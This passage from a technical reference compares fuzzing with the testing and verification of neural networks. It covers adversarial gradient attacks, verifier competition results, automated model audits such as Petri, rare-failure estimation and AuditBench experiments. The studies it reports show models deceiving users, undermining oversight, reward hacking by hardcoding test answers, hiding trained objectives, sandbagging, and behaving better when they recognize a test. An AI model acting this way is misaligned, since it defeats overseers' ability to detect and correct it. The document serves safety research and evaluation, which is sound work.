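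The tool's own developers ran these experiments on small networks, and one of the faults was planted. The NaN result is still good evidence for using some kind of coverage. Odena and Goodfellow point out that there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to a NaN, so a method that needs to measure its progress towards a failure has no obvious measure to use.

### Gradient attacks

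Such a measure usually exists for wrong labels. A gradient attack starts from an image that the network labels correctly and calculates the gradient, which is how much the output would change with each pixel. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the correct label less likely, and repeats. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), also resets any pixel that has changed too much to the edge of the permitted range.

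In the small network, an attack starts at x = 1, where y is 2 and falls by 1 for each unit of added brightness. Two steps of one unit lead to x = 3, where y is zero and the network fails. The `check` function gives no such guidance.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), shows how much this guidance can help. It compares 13 tools on the same problems. In one set of 1,080 cases, small classifiers receive a sentence as 30 numbers. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses PGD, found failures in all 662 cases that have one. SobolBox, which samples inputs and refines the most promising ones without using the network's internals, found failures in 203 on the same type of machine. SobolBox is one developer's project, so part of the gap may come from its implementation.

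Some classifiers hinder gradient attacks much as hard branches hinder fuzzers. Another set of 45 cases uses traffic-sign classifiers that round many internal values to +1 or −1. A small change to the image often leaves the rounded values unchanged, so the gradient gives little useful direction. This is probably one reason only three of the 13 tools solved any of these cases, although at least 36 of the cases contain a failure.

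Like a fuzzer's clean run, an attack that fails proves nothing.

### Bounds and case splits

Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds a permitted change that alters the answer or proves that none exists. It uses the fact that a ReLU neuron outputs either zero or its input. Once the verifier has fixed which of the two each neuron outputs, a simple ReLU network reduces to linear arithmetic.

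Suppose that somebody retrains the small network so that its last line becomes y = h₁ + h₂ − 1. For a brightness between 0 and 10, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 6. A quick calculation from these ranges gives a lower bound of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for y, which leaves open whether the network can fail. The bound is too pessimistic because the two neurons can't both be zero at the same brightness. The verifier therefore splits the problem:

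- If x is at most 4, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at least 2, so y is at least 1.
- If x is between 4 and 6, both neurons are active and their sum is (x − 4) + (6 − x) = 2, so y is exactly 1.
- If x is at least 6, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at least 2, so y is at least 1.

With both neurons inactive, x would have to be at most 4 and at least 6, which is impossible. The network therefore recognizes the sign at every brightness. In a large network, the verifier calculates new bounds after each split and drops every part that the bounds show to be safe, so it may need to examine only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

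For an image, the proof normally covers only changes up to a stated size, such as 2 of the 255 brightness steps for each pixel. It doesn't show that the original label was right, or that the network would still classify the sign correctly with a sticker on it.

### Attack first, then prove

Several verifiers try to find a failure before they attempt a proof. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first tests a fixed number of samples. If none of them fails, it computes approximate bounds, then tighter ones, and finally runs an exact analysis. SuperSimple runs PGD and then computes two kinds of bounds, but never splits the problem into cases. The competition entry ACT includes a fuzzer that mutates many inputs in parallel. Its developers describe the approach in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

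The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with case splits. Its developers' description in the competition report doesn't mention an initial attack, but the published running times are consistent with one. In the first aircraft cases on the list, the tool took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to report each failure and typically about two seconds to finish a proof.

SuperSimple gives a useful estimate of how much the stages that need little computation achieve. In the main track, it found 1,007 failures, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, on a machine without a graphics processor. It completed only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Much of its success came from the sentence classifiers, and without them it found only 66% as many failures as α,β-CROWN. It also solved no cases in eight of the 24 benchmarks and gave 14 wrong answers in another. Still, the stages that need more computation clearly contribute more to proofs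 than to finding failures.

They can also matter for failures that ordinary attacks miss. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains failures that its designers hid from PGD. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. However, the α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, and the results don't show whether case splits or a stronger attack explains the difference.

### How far verification reaches

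The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 cases, which concern images, aircraft, power grids and other applications. Eleven teams took part, compared with eight in the 2025 competition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe. α,β-CROWN found a failure in 35% of the cases, proved 59% safe and left 6% open, with one wrong answer. Without the easy sentence classifiers, the shares are 23%, 68% and 9%. Its results vary widely between benchmarks:

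| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Falsified | Proved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 47 | 139 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 33 | 127 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 100 s | 38 | 139 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 0 | 123 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 | 0 | 9 |
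| VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Verification has become much faster. When researchers first tested the 300-neuron aircraft networks, some cases took days and others never finished. α,β-CROWN now solves all 186 cases within two minutes each.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its cases allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny and label only about 60% of their images correctly, but their architecture is harder to analyse because it contains operations that, unlike ReLU, don't divide into two linear cases.

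These percentages also depend on how the designers selected the cases. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that a simple bound could prove safe. For the transformers, they also removed images on which PGD found a failure, which explains the zero in the table.

Tests that Kaulen ran for a new benchmark give a better picture of results on ordinary images. He gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images on each of six networks. The tool left 5% of the 60,000 cases undecided, and 14% on the worst network. One of the networks labels 83.5% of its images correctly. For changes of up to 2 brightness steps per pixel, the tool proved that the label would not change for 66.0% of all images and ran out of time on 6.6%. The other 10.9% that the network labels correctly are presumably images for which the tool found a failure. All six networks were specially trained to make such proofs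 possible, so results on other networks would probably be worse.

A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer cases contain hardly any known failures that could expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to supply proofs that others can check.

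Rounding causes another problem. Odena and Goodfellow objected in 2018 that the early verifier Reluplex analysed exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. The 2026 organizers checked every reported failure by running the actual network, but they acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still give different results on different systems.

### What carries over from software

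In both software fuzzing and classifier testing, it makes sense to start with the search that needs less compute, because each failure it finds makes the more demanding analysis of that case unnecessary. Driller's fuzzer produced most of its crashes without the solver, and SuperSimple's plain attack found most of the failures that the best verifier found. But the last stage of a verifier offers a guarantee that hybrid fuzzers such as QSYM no longer offer, because a sound verifier that completes its case splits has covered every permitted change.

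Coverage is a poorer guide for testing neural networks than for testing ordinary programs. Programmers write a branch because the program should behave differently on each side, so an input that takes a new branch often leads to something untested. Nobody wrote a separate rule for each neuron, and a network can fail on a combination of neurons that earlier tests had already activated separately. The gradient is usually a better guide because it directly measures progress towards a wrong answer. Coverage like TensorFuzz's remains useful mainly for failures that give no gradient to follow, such as a calculation that suddenly produces a NaN.

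## Language models: searching for rare failures and reasoning about them

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can prove that an image classifier keeps its answer when the pixels change slightly. No such tool exists for a large language model, because a prompt can contain thousands of words and nobody has a formula for "harmful" that a solver could check. Testers can still search for failures by running the model many times, or use its internal calculations to estimate how often it will fail.

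### Audits by other models

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates the search. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes how it divides the work:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which outlines a scenario and a behaviour to look for. In one of them, an AI financial adviser comes across a file announcing that it will soon receive new instructions to favour high-risk investments for all clients.
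2. An auditor model plays the user and simulates the surroundings, including the results of any tools that the target model calls. If one approach leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another.
3. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user.
4. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the instructions.

In Petri's first published run, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor, which gave 555 transcripts for each target. The same five models judged every transcript, which gave 2,775 scores per target. The audits found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. According to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026), the nonprofit Meridian Labs took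 over development in May 2026, and Anthropic says it has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Petri depends on its seeds at least as much as a fuzzer does. Anthropic found that models were good at producing variants of a scenario but not at inventing strategies from scratch, so an audit mostly covers situations a researcher has already thought of.

The results also depend on the background material the auditor receives. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied this material and ran about 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and material. Three judge models scored each audit from 1 to 10. One of the behaviours tested was reward hacking, in which the target cheats on a coding task that has no honest solution. When the auditor received a real codebase as inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one auditor-target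 pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. When it received records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average score rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

Slater and colleagues expected the records to help because they show where the target had cheated before. But most of the increase also appeared when the auditor received only the abstract of the benchmark paper. For the other two behaviours, neither kind of material had a consistent effect. A transcript of a target cheating is still evidence, whatever the auditor had read, but an average score is much weaker evidence because it depends on the auditor and its instructions as well as the target.

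### Forecasting failures from queries that did not fail

A few hundred audits will usually miss a failure that happens once in a million conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests in which nothing went wrong.

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can lead to different answers. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For one specific harmful text, the tester can calculate this chance from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the text to appear. This works for any query, even one that the model would refuse 99,999 times out of 100,000.

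The riskiest query in a large set is usually riskier than the riskiest one in a small set. Jones and colleagues found that the growth tends to follow a simple law. If p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries, then

log(1/p) ≈ C / n^k

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test. Suppose the expected maximum is one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. The logarithm (to base 10) has fallen from 6 to 4, and the law predicts that it falls by another third with each further factor of ten:

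| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000, and 86% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted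 to all the queries.

This is more information than the rule of three gives when a test finds no failures. But neither the forecast nor that rule covers an attacker who learns from each refusal.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on a narrower problem for which researchers can measure the right answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, feed random text to a small model that always outputs its highest-scoring token, where a token is a word or part of a word. They ask how often this will be a particular token t:

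Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from a known distribution

The researchers used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. To obtain reference probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 2^16 (65,536) model runs. Plain sampling would almost always return zero. Even the reference probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

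Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose an input consists of two words, each drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and the event occurs only if both are "red". Its probability is one in a million. If the tester instead picks "red" half the time for each word, the event occurs in a quarter of the samples. That is 250,000 times as often as under the original distribution, so each occurrence counts as 1/250,000, and the average over all samples is again one in a million. In a real model nobody knows in advance which words matter, so the two methods use gradients to find tokens that raise the score of t.

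Their main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, needs no input that triggers the event. It records the model's internal activations just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records give 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the event requires an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs once in 10,000 runs. The real records will contain each value about seven times, but probably never both together. About 43 of the 4.3 billion artificial records will contain both, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million. The estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts may not be.

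Both importance sampling methods did better than the decomposition in Wu and Hilton's tests. A simple bell-curve estimate was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Search therefore did better in this comparison too, although both importance sampling methods used the model's gradients to guide it.

The margin is less certain. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which made the chosen error measure infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to reference values for other tokens, which nobody would have for a large model. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero and so needs no such adjustment. They found that the decomposition overestimates rare probabilities,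 which helps if underestimates are penalized heavily. Their own method had less bias and did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally.

Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into stages. At each stage, it measures how far t's score is below the leading token's, keeps the activations that come closest, and generates new ones near them. If a tenth of the activations pass each of eight stages, the estimated probability is (1/10)^8, or one in 100 million. AFL similarly built a JPEG from the word "hello" by keeping inputs that got slightly further. However, the new activations come from a fitted distribution, so some may not correspond to any text.

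*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to full answers. For a fixed query, it samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration. According to Parulekar and Liu, this needs far fewer samples than plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that need no failing input because search has a fundamental limit. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Such an estimate comes without an example, however. QSYM could tolerate wrong answers from its solver because the fuzzer ran each one, but nobody can check an estimated probability of one in a trillion with a single run.

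### Estimates without running the network

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) focused its research on outperforming random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, gives the underlying conjecture that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well.

For example, if the input to a single ReLU neuron follows a standard normal distribution, a formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from a thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.02. ARC's algorithm similarly carries an approximate distribution through all the layers. Earlier methods tracked mainly averages and covariances, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends them to finer details of the distribution.

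*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It sometimes estimated the probability of a rare event to within 30%, even when that probability was 100 times too small for sampling to detect with a similar amount of arithmetic. In practice, it often took longer than sampling because ARC had not optimized the code for real hardware.

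These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates the specific structure that makes a model useful, and the current algorithm doesn't track that structure. ARC is working on trained networks and has launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random ones. Its long-term plan, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. So far, the evidence for this plan comes from networks very unlike language models.

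### Finding planted behaviours from outside and inside

Other researchers have compared behavioural search with analysis of a model's internals by planting a behaviour and asking investigators to find it. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues gave a model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to hide that objective. Three of four human teams discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four results are too few to rank the tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges the same problem in a contest where one team of investigators examined ten models to find those that deliberately did badly on tests.

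Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

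The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best three tools, which used a helper model to write many varied prompts, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Access to a set of Petri transcripts lowered it to 30.9%, partly because the agent followed up Petri's suggestions instead of exploring for itself.

Tools that read or alter internal activations helped only on the easiest group of models, where they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation. On models with more thorough training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse. In one case, a tool that translates activations into labelled features raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, because it pointed the agent towards AI regulation. But with two of the prompting tools, the agent succeeded 15 times in 16 on the same model.

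The *AuditBench* results favour prompting at present, and a commenter on the paper's LessWrong announcement took them as a reason to put less effort into new internal methods. But the agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often failed to use good evidence. When it investigated a model that cheated by hardcoding the answers to tests, the internal tool highlighted features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles. Driller's solver gave the fuzzer a finished input, whereas an internal feature is only a hint that somebody has to turn into a test.

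The planted behaviours may also be unrepresentative. Brief extra training leaves traces that are probably easier to find than a tendency that developed gradually.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose systems that come with a quantitative guarantee. Such a system needs three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
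- a safety specification, which states what must not happen;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives a sound upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system schedules power stations, and one line can carry at most 100 megawatts. In the world model, demand at the far end is always between 60 and 90 megawatts. The verifier can then show that the schedule never overloads the line, without analysing the neural network that produced the schedule. If demand reaches 110 megawatts, the proof is still valid for the model but no longer applies to the real line.

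This dependence on the world model is the main objection to the proposal. Most of KLEE's description came from the program's own code, but its developers still had to model the operating system by hand. Nobody has comparable code for a hospital or an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the model need not be complete, that its detail should depend on the use, and that it should overestimate the possible effects where feasible. This works for the power line, where engineers can allow for 120 megawatts and build in more capacity. But if a model allows for almost anything, almost no plan will pass. For a general chatbot, the world model would have to predict what readers do with an answer, and the specification would have to define harm to them. The proposal is therefore much more convincing for narrow engineering tasks than for open-ended conversation.

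The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first led. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes the original aim as showing that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical fields. The programme's Technical Area 2 was to develop a general-purpose workflow for such AI systems.

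ARIA cancelled the second phase of that part shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explains that the programme would probably have selected no team, and that its leaders now expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the capabilities the team would have developed. Ammann has since become director. The current plan, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, focuses on mathematical tools and cybersecurity, with possible demonstrations in secure software, power grids, supply chains and clinical trials. The decision leaves the general-purpose version undemonstrated, though it doesn't show that the guarantees are unattainable. Most of the remaining applications are in areas where engineers already have usable models.

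### How far the comparison with fuzzing holds

The success of fuzzing depended on conditions that language models meet only in part. The comparison that follows is this reference's own.

Finding rare failures by random testing takes many trials, so each trial must use little time and compute. Anthropic ran 7,770 audits of 14 models, and a fuzzer at 1,000 runs a second would complete that many trials in less than eight seconds. Even if the 555 audits of one model were independent and all clean, the rule of three would only put its failure rate below about 0.5% for scenarios of that kind. Wu and Hilton could collect billions of single answers from a small model because each answer takes far less compute than an audit. Slower trials also strengthen the case for analysis, because in Böhme and Paul's model they reduce the time a targeted test takes relative to a random one.

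A fuzzer also needs a reliable oracle. AddressSanitizer almost never reports a memory error that isn't there, but the judges in Slater and colleagues' audits agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Judging errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains a real failure, and a judge catches every one but also flags 1% of the harmless transcripts. In a million transcripts it would flag about 10,100, of which 100 would be real. Human reviewers can sort these out, but they have more to read as the number of trials grows. Some behaviours have a better oracle. For instance, if a coding task has no honest solution, a program that passes its tests must have cheated.

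Feedback that rewards partial progress is available more often than the first two conditions might suggest. Two queries that both fail to produce the behaviour can still have different elicitation probabilities, and Petri's auditor can adapt to each reply. But each seed has its own independent auditor, so Petri has no shared corpus to carry discoveries from one audit to another. There may also be no partial progress to observe. If a model misbehaves only when it reads one exact phrase, a tester would get as little guidance as a fuzzer gets from `check`.

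A clean audit of a language model is weaker evidence than a clean fuzzing run, because the model, unlike a fuzzed program, may recognize the test and behave better than it would in use.

Finally, developers must be able to tolerate a failure until they have repaired it. When the Coreutils developers corrected the calculation in `pr`, they removed the overflow for every input that could trigger it. Developers of language models usually train on the failures they have found, and Wu and Hilton note that this often protects only weakly against failures that a different search would find. Gradual improvement over several versions may be acceptable for flattery or wrong citations, but not for an action that must never happen. Jones and colleagues note that deployed models answer billions of queries a day, so a failure that occurs in one in a billion queries would happen about once a day or more.
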